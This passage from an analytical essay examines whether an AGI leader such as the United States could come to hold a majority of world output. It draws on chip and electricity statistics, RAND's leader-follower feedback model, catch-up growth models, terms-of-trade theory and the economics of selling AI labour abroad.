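Those chips are running a finished model, which is easier than training a new one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. A follower that copies its models has less need to train them, so Huawei's chips could be more useful for deploying AI than for catching up in research.

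Other followers can't count on Chinese chips. Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Cheap electricity doesn't solve the problem either. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, compared the cost of producing computing power in 85 countries and found that it differs by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware is most of the cost and has a world price. Expensive finance or buyers' distrust of a country's laws could easily cancel out that advantage.

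### Electricity, factories and robots

China has the advantage in the other inputs an industrial build-out needs. The table gives approximate 2024 figures from the energy research group Ember, national energy agencies, the World Bank and the International Federation of Robotics.

| | China | United States | China as a multiple of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated | 10,000 TWh | 4,400 TWh | 2.3 |
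| Generating capacity added in the year | 430 GW | 50 GW | 9 |
| Manufacturing output (value added, market rates) | $4.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | 1.6 |
| Industrial robots in use | 2.0 million | 0.4 million | 5 |
| Industrial robots installed in the year | 295,000 | 34,000 | 9 |

The figures for new capacity somewhat overstate China's advantage, because much of it is solar and wind, which run at full capacity only part of the time. But China's electricity generation also rose by about 600 terawatt-hours that year, more than four times the 140 terawatt-hours that its data centres used, according to ARI's *The Weakest Link*. American data centres used between 184 and 231 terawatt-hours. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues likewise describe advanced chips as America's main advantage, and list electricity and the number of new science and engineering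 PhDs among China's.

### Losing the race to AGI and winning the build-out

A country that gets AGI later than its rivals could therefore still stay ahead in physical output if it has more power stations, factories and robots, because automated growth starts from those that already exist.

If physical output doubled every year, the United States would need 1.2 years to match China's present electricity generation and 2.3 years to match its stock of robots. China could therefore start growing that much later and still match the United States on these measures. If China started only seven months later and then grew at the same rate, it would still generate about 1.5 times as much electricity as the United States. A short head start would matter even less early on, because Binder expects the first doubling of electricity to be slow.

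Chinese policy seems to fit this strategy. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to apply AI, not to reach AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Brookings describes a focus on efficient models, adoption and integration. In Freedom Frequency, Wang calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society". This difference would matter if permits and lawsuits set the pace of construction.

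However, China might not have enough chips to run its factories on AI. It has roughly one H100-equivalent per industrial robot, while the United States has about 35 per robot. Whether that is enough for China depends on how much computing power each robot needs. A robot that repeats a few movements could run on a cheap onboard chip, but a robot planning an unfamiliar repair might need much more computing power. The AI that designs and manages the factory would also need chips.

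The United States could also make up for its smaller industrial base by using factories in allied countries, particularly Japan, South Korea and Germany. No country can easily build the whole AI supply chain alone. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and find that national strategies often overlook essential parts, such as networking hardware and chip packaging. China looks more vulnerable than the United States to losing foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply.

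The case for China winning the build-out is therefore strong if its AI is only months behind and robots need little computing power. It is much weaker if the American lead grows to several years or if China's chip shortage gets as bad as Epoch AI expects.

### Which countries use AI

A country can have access to AI and still use it little. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. A country scores 1 if the two shares are equal.

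| Country | Claude use relative to working-age population |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7 |
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Australia | 4.1 |
| South Korea | 3.7 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

The United States had the largest share of total Claude use in 2025, at 21.6 percent, followed by India at 7.2 percent. These figures cover only one company's chatbot, and they exclude China, the most important follower, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there.

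Much of the difference comes from the kinds of jobs people do. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that office and other knowledge work accounts for 61 percent of employment in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique. It scores 141 countries by how much of their workers' time current AI could save, from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. A country that scores 0.10 higher has about 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person, and in Microsoft's data for early 2026, the share of its working-age people using generative AI is 19 percentage points higher.

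An IMF paper based on activity on Windows devices also finds that poor countries use language models less. Even in the IMF's high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, AI adds only about 4 percent to output over ten years.

AGI would weaken this link, since it could do farm and factory work too, but firms would still have to reorganise. Appel and colleagues find that AI needs a lot of information about a business to do complex work, and suggest that some firms will first have to modernise their data and change how they operate. A more capable AI might do much of this itself, but only if managers gave it access and authority.

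### Arriving sooner but spreading less

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries over about two centuries. They found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. The internet arrived about six years later than in rich countries, and personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years later. But countries now differ more in how intensively they use a technology after it arrives. A few engineers in a capital city can bring a technology into a country, but using it throughout the economy takes equipment, skills and money.

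Automation might follow the same pattern, partly because wages differ between countries. Suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year, including finance, maintenance and power. In Seattle, where the worker earns $65,000, the employer would save $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker earns $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. The robot's cost would have to fall by 96 percent to match that wage. If the cost halved every three years, that would take about 14 years, although an industrial explosion could make robots cheaper much faster.

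Low wages don't always prevent automation. China's wages are well below America's, yet it installs nearly nine times as many industrial robots. China has the factories to use them, and a car plant that already has robots can add better ones. Zambia would have to build the car plant first, probably with more expensive loans and a less reliable supply of electricity.

Slow automation in poorer countries would not by itself give the United States a majority of world output. Suppose the advanced economies and China automate at the same rate, while output everywhere else stays constant. At purchasing power parity (PPP), these economies now produce 59 percent of world output, and their combined share would approach 100 percent as they grew. The American share would rise from 15 percent to at most 25 percent, and China's from 20 percent to at most 33 percent. The advanced economies as a group would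 approach two-thirds of world output, so a US-led bloc that included most of them could gain a majority without a head start over China.

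## What do models of a leader and a follower predict?

So far, the length of the leader's head start has been an assumption. But a lead can grow if the leader spends its extra income on more chips, or shrink as others copy its technology. RAND's model, by the economist Tobias Sytsma, includes both effects. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a state in which economic feedback keeps widening the gap faster than the follower can close it.

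In both economies in the model, AI can replace human workers at every task. The model tracks the leader's advantage in technology (how good its AI is), deployment (how much work AI does) and hardware (how much AI its chips, data centres and power supply can run).

### How the gaps change

RAND measures each gap as the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. If X, Z and H are the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and Y is the gap in income per person, the yearly changes are:

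Change in X = φ + λx·X + β·Z

Change in Z = ξ + ρ·X + λz·Z − τ·(Z − H)

Change in H = ψ + μ·Y + λh·H

The first term in each equation is the head start, a temporary push that lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. The leader's technology also improves as the leader learns from using AI, better technology leads to more deployment, and higher income pays for more hardware. The term with τ applies only when the leader has deployed more AI than its hardware can run, in which case the excess adds nothing to learning.

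| Symbol | Meaning | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether a technology lead fades (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast a deployment lead fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware lead fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
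| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Size of the head start | 0 to 1 |

Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as factories and vehicles. If investors respond immediately to higher productivity, the income gap is X + Z, so a leader with twice the technology and twice the deployment has four times the income. If they respond slowly, the gap takes years to reach that size.

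### How a lead can grow without self-improving AI

If λx is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying, and any lead grows. The gap can also widen in two ways when λx is negative.

One is a loop between technology and deployment. The leader's AI improves because it is in wide use, and better AI is useful for more jobs. When hardware is plentiful, the gap widens if

βρ > λxλz

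The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that erode the lead. Suppose each lead would fade by 20 percent a year on its own, so that the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the leads disappear. If both are 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and both leads grow by 10 percent a year. The leads are logarithms of ratios, so the ratios themselves grow much faster. A twofold lead becomes fourfold after 7 years, sixteenfold after 14 and 256-fold after 21.

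The other loop runs through hardware. The leader's higher income buys chips and data centres, which let it use more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income further. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, this loop widens the gap if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

If the technology and hardware leads would each fade by 20 percent a year and β is 0.9, the gap widens once μ exceeds about 0.036. On RAND's scale, that means investing an extra 3.6 percent of GDP in AI infrastructure each year. Four American technology companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, which is about 2 percent of American GDP.

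Scarce hardware can also keep a lead from growing explosively. In one of RAND's examples, the loop between technology and deployment is strong enough to widen the gap (0.08, against a threshold of 0.0225), but hardware is scarce and the hardware loop is too weak (0.010, against a threshold of 0.015). The leader stays ahead for 20 years, but its lead doesn't explode.

RAND suggests that China could gain an advantage by building and deploying faster, even without the best models. The hardware loop would help China less than one might expect from its many factories and power stations, because hardware here means the capacity to run AI, and China is short of chips.

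### What the simulations found

RAND ran the model 4,000 times with random values from the ranges in the table. The runs covered four lengths of head start, with either fast or slow investment.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | Hundredfold gap within 20 years, fast investment | Hundredfold gap within 20 years, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
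| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining runs, the gap was on course to widen but had not reached a hundredfold. On average, the leader in those runs had only 1.3 times the follower's income after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

Technology that feeds on itself was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. These runs took about 10 years on average, though RAND reports that some took as little as three. The other 82 runs took a median of about 14.5 years. The hardware loop drove 80 of them, and the loop between technology and deployment drove the other two.

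The second loop is so rare because deployment soon outgrows the available chips and data centres, and the loop can't continue for long without more of them. It is usually strong enough to start, since about six in seven of the runs with a negative λx should satisfy the condition βρ > λxλz, given the ranges in the table.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

The results depend heavily on the range RAND assumes for λx. RAND treats every value from −0.30 to 0.50 as equally likely, and technology feeds on itself when λx is positive, so by assumption this happens in 62.5 percent of the 4,000 runs, or about 2,500. Of those, 78 percent reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so runs, only about 5 percent did, and the gap closed in more than half.

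A reader who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advances in technology will speed up further advances in this way should therefore expect about a 13 percent chance of a hundredfold gap, rather than a 50 percent chance.

The upper limit of 0.50 is uncertain. RAND starts from an estimate that automated research could make software progress about four times as fast. It then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after copying. If only a tenth remained, the limit would be about 0.2, and technological progress would become self-reinforcing in about 40 percent of runs.

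There is little direct evidence for either sign. Since 2023, the lag between the best AI models and followers' models has mostly stayed within a few months of its current length, which suggests that the lead is neither fading rapidly nor growing explosively. No laboratory has yet fully automated its research, so λx could still rise. RAND has no data for β and ρ, which it says are "entirely without empirical precedent".

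The assumed head start also partly determines the outcome. With mid-range values, a two-year head start would make the leader's income 7.4 times the follower's if investment responded quickly, before counting any feedback or catch-up. If a country with a quarter of world output grew that much relative to everyone else, it would have 71 percent. A three-month head start would bring it to only 30 percent. The two-year head start would therefore produce the majority by itself, and the feedback would only enlarge it.

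In the model, catch-up removes the same fraction of a lead each year, however large the lead is. In reality, a follower that is further behind has more to copy. RAND notes that if catch-up strengthened as the gap widened, fewer runs would diverge, and those that did would level off at a large but finite gap. The model also leaves out trade in goods and services, and allies who might help either side.

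Another simplifying assumption is that AI can replace people at everything. In an appendix, RAND finds that if people remain important in production, extra AI adds less to output and the feedback weakens, although the gap can still widen.

The results of other simulations also depend on their inputs. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, find that China could catch up with the United States, but they assume that Chinese AI improves faster, at a rate based on how quickly the internet spread in China.

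### Could the follower still stop the leader?

RAND replayed the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, adding countermeasures once the gap was fivefold. The stronger package, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Countermeasure | Hundredfold gap avoided, technology feeds on itself | Hundredfold gap avoided, other runs |
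|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The success rate against self-reinforcing technology is low partly because the simulated measures are mild. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so λx stays positive in most of those runs. A measure that did more to slow the leader's research, or to speed up copying, could work much better.

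RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial worked about 25 percent of the time if it began early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

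A country could produce a majority of world output even without a hundredfold gap. If it started with a quarter of world output, a fivefold rise relative to everyone else would bring its share to 63 percent.

RAND's summary describes falling behind as "essentially permanent", but the conclusion says a decisive economic advantage need not last. The feedback could weaken, or the follower could find a response that the model leaves out. The simulations end after 20 years, so they can't show what happens once growth slows.

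### A fixed delay while growth speeds up

A gap can also open without any of RAND's feedback loops. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), considers what happens if developing countries get the same boost from AI as rich ones, but later. It argues for helping poorer countries adopt AI sooner. Its historical example is Mali, where output per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

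*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the essay's technical note, treats the economy as a long list of tasks. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. As machines get cheaper, they take over more tasks, and growth speeds up because fewer tasks have to wait for people.

In the main scenario, the leading economies automate all their remaining tasks over 15 years, and their annual growth rises from 2 to 18 percent. The 18 percent comes from a model by Korinek and Suh in which a fully automated economy invests 56 percent of its output. At that rate, output would double about every four years, much more slowly than in Binder's estimates.

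Developing countries follow the same path 10 years later, because lower wages and costlier machines delay automation. If the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is ten times less favourable than in the leading economies, and machine costs halve every three years, the delay is

3 × log2(10) ≈ 10 years

Latham-Proença checks this against the six-to-eight-year lags that Comin and Mestieri found for recent digital technologies, and adds a few years to account for less intensive use.

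A fixed gap in time becomes a larger gap in income as growth speeds up, as in Davidson's comparison of two economies 14 years apart. Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists going downhill, where a rider who stays 30 seconds ahead gets further ahead in metres as the road steepens.

The gap stops widening after 25 years, when the developing countries have also finished automating. By then, the boost has added 16 percentage points to annual growth, and they are 10 years behind. Their income is therefore smaller than it would have been without the delay by a factor of

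e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95

This leaves them with about a fifth of the income they would have had if they had adopted AI immediately. They still become much richer than they are today. The table applies the same formula to other delays and final growth rates.

| Final growth rate | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% (half of the remaining tasks automated) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
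| 12.1% (three-quarters automated) | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 7.5 times |
| 18% (all automated) | 2.2 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 30% (all automated, faster growth) | 4.1 times | 16 times | 270 times |

The largest of these gaps are less plausible because they require both fast growth and a long delay, which are hard to combine in this model. Rapidly falling machine costs speed up automation in the leading economies, but they also make machines worthwhile sooner in poorer ones. If machine costs halved every year instead of every three years, the 10-year delay would shrink to 3.3 years. With output doubling every year, the gap would then be about tenfold, compared with about a thousandfold after a 10-year delay.

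### Why the delay doesn't produce a majority

Even a fivefold loss for developing countries would do little to give one country a majority of world output. The 5.4 billion people in the model have an average income of about $4,200 and produce about 18 percent of world output at market exchange rates. After the delay, they would produce about 5 percent. If China and the other leading economies grew as fast as the United States, the American share would rise only from 25 to 29 percent.

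Whether even this gap would last depends on what happens to growth afterwards, and Coefficient Giving describes several possibilities. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap stays at about fivefold. If the boost from AI fades, developing countries catch up, because the last of the boost reaches them after the leading economies have slowed. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening.

The last possibility is that developing countries grow faster than the leaders and close the gap while growth is still high. The essay treats this as the best outcome but warns against relying on it. Catching up this way would require growth to come mainly from ideas that poorer countries could copy for free, rather than from machines they would have to buy. Latham-Proença adds that poor infrastructure or institutions might make their boost smaller as well as later.

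### When investment can move between countries

Latham-Proença's model leaves out investment between countries. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) includes it in a model of 17 regions that covers almost all of the world's people. Capital can move freely, and each region chooses every year whether to use the latest automation. In the baseline, India, Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa don't adopt it this century, because their labour is cheap relative to capital.

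In the paper's fastest AI scenario, capital owners' share of American income rises from 34 percent in 2017 to 60 percent in 2050. The United States and China each had between 16 and 17 percent of world GDP in 2017. By the end of the century in this scenario, the United States has 25.3 percent and China has 16.9 percent. Without the faster automation, they would have 14.4 and 14.9 percent.

Automation therefore helps the United States considerably but leaves it far from a majority of world output. Growth never becomes explosive in the model, because people remain necessary and work stops shifting to machines in 2050. Since the modeled change is large but limited, the result is weak evidence about an economy that can build machines to replace all its workers.

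It does show how a leader could gain at others' expense without coercing anyone. Benzell and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of AI raised American output in 2050 by 71 percent but left world output almost unchanged. Investment moved to the United States, where it earned more, leaving other regions with less capital.

Foreign investors would keep a claim on what their capital produced. In the baseline, foreigners own more than half of the capital in the United States by 2100, and the United States receives 13.6 percent of world income, slightly less than its share of world output.

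## Does trade pass the leader's gains on to other countries?

When a leader automates, its goods get cheaper, so its customers abroad gain too. Lower prices also mean that a leader that doubles its output may not double its income. More of the gain reaches other countries if they can sell something that the leader's machines can't replace.

### Why a far more productive country still trades

A country gains from trade by specialising in what it gives up least to produce, which economists call its comparative advantage. Suppose a robot in the leading country can produce 100 circuit boards or 20 kilos of coffee in an hour, and a worker in a follower country can produce 1 board or 2 kilos of coffee. The leader is better at both, but it gives up 5 boards for each kilo of coffee it produces, while the follower gives up only half a board. If they trade at 2 boards per kilo, the leader gives up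 2 boards for each kilo instead of 5, and the follower's worker gets 4 boards for an hour spent producing coffee instead of the 1 board they could have made.

The leader will never pay more than 5 boards for a kilo of coffee, because at that price it could grow its own. The worker can therefore earn at most 10 boards an hour. If the robots become ten times better at both tasks, that limit stays the same, while a robot produces 1,000 boards an hour. The limit rises only if the robots improve more at making boards than at growing coffee.

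Countries can gain from trade whenever their relative costs differ by more than the cost of shipping, so United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* goes too far when it argues that AI is causing the whole framework of comparative advantage to collapse. But a follower's earnings from its comparative advantage could become very small next to the leader's income.

### What happens when exports get cheaper

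A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. They usually get worse when the country exports much more of the same goods, because it has to cut prices to find buyers.

Suppose two economies of equal size each make one good, and people in both want some of each. The leader's output then rises 100-fold while the follower's stays the same. The result depends on σ, which measures how easily buyers substitute one good for the other. The relative price of the leader's good falls by a factor of 100^(1/σ), so the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's becomes

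100 / 100^(1/σ) = 100^(1 − 1/σ)

| σ | Fall in the relative price of the leader's good | Leader's income relative to the follower's | Leader's share of income | Rise in what the follower can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000-fold | 0.01 | 1% | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 100-fold | 1 | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 10-fold | 10 | 91% | 5.5 times |
| 4 | 3.2-fold | 32 | 97% | 2.5 times |

In every row, the follower gets richer without producing more, even where its share of income collapses. So trade can pass on large gains and still leave the leader with an overwhelming majority.

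When σ is below 1, the leader becomes poorer by producing more, as farmers sometimes do after a bumper harvest. A leader with control over its exports would sell less. How strongly demand responds to price also matters for countries that buy AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models a developing economy, notes that a fall in the world price of AI could raise or lower the country's import bill, depending on how much more AI it then buys.

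A leader that starts with a quarter of world income must double its output 1.6 times to reach half if prices stay the same. With σ at 4 it needs 2.1 doublings, and with σ at 2 it needs 3.2. If σ is 1 or less, it cannot reach half by making more of the same goods.

### Why fast investors haven't outgrown everyone else

*The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) uses the terms of trade to explain why the spread of incomes between countries changed little from 1960 to 1990, although some countries invested much more than others. In their model, each country makes different goods. A country that builds up capital quickly makes more of its own goods, so their price falls. That lowers the return on its capital, and it invests less. Meanwhile, its demand for imports raises the return on capital elsewhere. In the long run, all countries grow at the same rate, even if they never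 share technology.

Acemoglu and Ventura tested whether growth worsens a country's terms of trade, using data on 79 countries from 1965 to 1985. Overall growth showed no relation to the terms of trade, as one would expect if some countries grew by making better products, which they could sell without cutting prices. The researchers therefore isolated the growth that came from accumulating capital, and found that an extra percentage point of it a year worsened a country's terms of trade by about 0.6 points a year.

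That implies a σ of about 2.6, at which a 100-fold rise in output would give the leader 94 percent of income in the two-country example. The estimate is imprecise, but any value in its 95 percent confidence interval would give the leader between 90 and 99 percent. Most estimates for individual industries fall between 2 and 10, which would also give the leader a large majority. All these estimates come from ordinary changes in trade, and buyers might respond less to falling prices once they had a hundred times as much of something.

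A stable distribution can still be unequal. With Acemoglu and Ventura's figures, if a country can buy 23 percent more machinery for the same money, its income relative to other countries eventually triples. That would take a leader from a quarter of world income to half. The stabilising force is also slow. It closes about 1.1 percent of the remaining distance to a country's long-run position each year, so covering half the distance takes about 60 years. If the world economy doubled every year, the same formula implies that this would take about eight years, which is still much longer than the head starts that could produce a majority.

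Full automation could weaken the effect that passes the leader's gains on to other countries. Acemoglu and Ventura's result requires the range of goods a country makes to grow more slowly than its income. In their model, this happens because starting a new product line takes workers, whose wages rise as the country gets richer. If AI could do that work cheaply, the leader could keep adding new products instead of selling ever more of the old ones, and its export prices would not have to fall. A leader that used most of its output at home to build more factories would also depend less on foreign buyers.

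### What trade does with today's AI

*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how gains from AI short of AGI would spread through trade. It combines forecasts of how many firms will adopt AI with a model of 76 economies and the rest of the world. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person in OECD countries over the next decade. The United States is near the top of that range. In some Latin American and eastern European countries, up to half of the gain comes from abroad through cheaper imports.

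They also test what happens to a country that doesn't adopt AI when every other country does. It pays less for imports, but foreign competitors undercut its exports, so its terms of trade could improve or worsen. Countries that sell services such as finance and software lose the most, because AI raises productivity most in those services.

The model assumes that AI companies compete enough for the gains to reach their customers, and it leaves out the profits that AI developers might earn abroad. It therefore probably understates how much of the gains a leader with a monopoly could keep.

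### When progress makes an exporter poorer

In the example of two goods, the follower gains because the leader gets better at making something different. A follower can lose if new technology replaces what it sells. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show this with a country that exports natural resources to advanced economies, which combine them with skilled labour:

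Y = L^γ × N^(1−γ)

Suppose the world produces its output from skilled labour and natural resources, with half a unit of resources for each unit of labour, and a resource exporter receives 20 percent of world income. If an invention that saves resources cuts the exporter's share to 10 percent, world output rises by 7 percent but the exporter's income falls by 46 percent. The exporter gains from such an invention only if resources are so scarce that the growth in output outweighs the fall in its share.

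Countries that export goods made with cheap labour face the same problem. If machines can sew shirts, a country that sells shirts to buy food could become poorer in absolute terms. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that its workers' incomes could fall below subsistence. They think China has developed far enough to be among the winners.

But resource exporters win in one case in their analysis, where machines can fully replace workers but not natural resources. Wages then can't rise above what a machine costs for the same work, and in the long run all the gains from higher productivity go to the owners of resources. If machines can replace resources but not workers, those gains go to workers instead.

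AGI that could do physical work would be closer to the case in which resource owners win, at least at first. That would help Chile, which has copper, and hurt Bangladesh, which mainly has workers. Korinek's lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes land as the bottleneck for most of history, until the Industrial Revolution made labour scarce, and suggests that AI may end that scarcity.

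### If AI replaces skilled workers first

*What will AI do to global inequality?*, a 2026 essay, uses the Heckscher–Ohlin model to analyse wages. In the model, countries export goods that make heavy use of the resources they have in abundance. The North has many skilled workers and the South many unskilled ones. Free trade equalises the pay of workers with the same skills, so the North is richer only because more of its workers are skilled.

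The essay assumes that AI can perfectly replace skilled workers but not unskilled ones. As AI becomes abundant, skilled work gets cheap and unskilled work becomes relatively scarce, so the pay gap between them disappears. Average wages in the North and South then converge.

Incomes still diverge, because the owners of AI receive what skilled workers used to earn. The essay assumes that the North receives 80 percent of this income. Most of the world's people live in the South, so it would have to own about two-thirds of the world's claims on AI income to keep inequality between the two regions from rising. It now owns a low single-digit percentage of AI capital. Even so, the South probably gets richer in absolute terms.

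The essay lists several weaknesses in the model. Differences in skill explain only about half of the income gap between countries, AI might make skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, and the model doesn't include growth. The essay also notes that if AI companies competed hard enough, the price of AI work would fall towards the cost of electricity, most of the gain would go to users, and owning AI would matter much less.

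The wage result would probably not hold if AGI could also run robots, because unskilled work would then become abundant too. The essay cites a 2022 paper by Alonso and colleagues in which robots replace unskilled workers and countries diverge. Convergence could therefore be a temporary effect of automating office work before physical work.

### What could followers still sell?

In an interview with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that "what is scarce tells you where the value will accrue". An owner of something scarce can charge more than it costs to supply, and economists call the difference a rent. If the leader made everything except the things that machines can't replace, other countries would have to earn more than half of world income from rents and wages for those things to keep the leader from having a majority.

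Minerals are a long way from that today, since mining is about 1 percent of American output. If the supply of minerals stayed fixed and σ between minerals and machine-made goods were 0.5, minerals would earn half of all income once the output of machine-made goods had risen about 100-fold, or after nearly seven doublings. The leader might need only two or three doublings to reach a majority, so it could hold one for a while before mineral owners' growing share of income ended it.

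Services provided by people could keep their value if customers insist on a human carer, teacher or musician. Economists disagree about how much of world income these services would take. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, which implies that spending would shift towards whatever only people can do. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) argues that labour's share of GDP would fall towards zero, because the work left to people would not be essential for growth.

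Even expensive human services might not help other countries much, because most are sold locally. A barber in Lagos charges what people in Lagos can pay. If Chicago became much richer, its barbers could charge far more, which would raise the American share of world GDP at market exchange rates.

Followers would need to attract customers from abroad or send workers there. *What can poor countries sell in the AI age?* discusses both options. Africa earned $42.6 billion from tourism in 2024, about 0.04 percent of world GDP. Remittances, the money that migrants send home, brought poor countries about $654 billion, or 0.6 percent of world GDP. The essay considers care work abroad the most promising option for many countries, though governments can close that route, as Britain did to new overseas care workers in 2025. Migration also would not raise a follower's share of world output, because a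 Filipino nurse working in Houston adds to American GDP.

### Could the leader find substitutes?

High rents on scarce resources would give the leader a reason to look for substitutes. In the early twentieth century, German chemists learned to make nitrogen fertiliser from air, which destroyed most of the market for nitrate from Chile's deserts. AI that sped up research could find such substitutes sooner.

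The leader could also build solar farms on its own land. Solar farms produce a year-round average of roughly 10 watts per square metre. If they covered a tenth of the United States, they would generate about 18 times as much electricity as the country does now, enough for its supply to double four times. So the United States would not need sunny land abroad until well after it could have reached a majority of world output.

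Buyers sometimes refuse cheaper foreign energy. A proposed cable from Morocco would have supplied 8 percent of Britain's electricity at about half the price of power from Britain's new nuclear plant, but the government declined to back it because the power was not "home-grown".

Competition between followers could also push rents down. On some projects, pay for data labellers in the Philippines fell from $10 a task to less than one cent as the work moved to cheaper countries. Copper exporters could undercut one another in the same way unless they agreed to limit sales.

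The most secure rents come from things whose value depends on where they are found. Rwanda charges tourists $1,500 a day to see its gorillas, and no factory can make a substitute for seeing them in the wild. But Rwanda can't sell many more permits, so this income could grow as fast as the leader's automated economy only if the permit price did too.

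## How much income could a leader earn by selling AI labour abroad?

A leader could also sell the work of its AI directly. A bank in Jakarta that pays staff to check loan applications could instead pay an American company to check them with a model. If one provider took over every foreign job that people can do remotely, and charged as much as the workers it replaced, it would earn about 16 percent of today's world income. Competition between providers could cut that to a fraction of one percent.

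### Which country's GDP the fee counts toward

Business customers usually pay for AI by use. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much data its models process. Fees from customers abroad are income from service exports, like a consultant's fees from foreign clients.

Suppose an insurer in Munich pays local staff $100,000 a year to handle claims. The table shows how much would count toward each country's GDP if someone else did the work. It assumes that the insurer keeps any savings as profit and that its former staff find no other jobs.

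| Who handles the claims | Germany | Philippines | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local staff, for $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A firm in Manila, for $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| American AI in an American data centre, for $30,000 | $70,000 | 0 | $30,000 | 0 |
| American AI in a Norwegian data centre, for $30,000 | $70,000 | 0 | $18,000 | $12,000 |

If the former staff find other jobs that pay more than $30,000 in total, German GDP ends up higher than before. Gross national income (GNI) depends on where the provider's shareholders live. If a Canadian pension fund owns a tenth of the provider, a tenth of the dividends count towards Canada's GNI.

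A large part of the fee can go to the data centre. Anthropic spent 48 percent of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). A leader that ran short of electricity and put its data centres abroad would therefore give up much of the gain in GDP.

### American AI in a German factory

In Davidson's example in the Forethought essay, American AI teaches German workers to build better robots. How much the AI provider earns from this depends partly on whether it has competitors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI raises the value one factory adds by $60 million a year. A provider with no rivals might charge $50 million, leaving the German firm with $10 million. If several providers offered equally good AI, the price might fall close to the cost of running it, perhaps $3 million,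 and the German firm would keep $57 million.

Either way, the factory and its robots are in Germany, and the German government can tax the wages and the firm's remaining profit. Davidson expects this pattern to continue, because robots in Germany would build the next generation of robots there. Since most factories are already outside the United States, he expects most manufacturing to remain abroad after AGI, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

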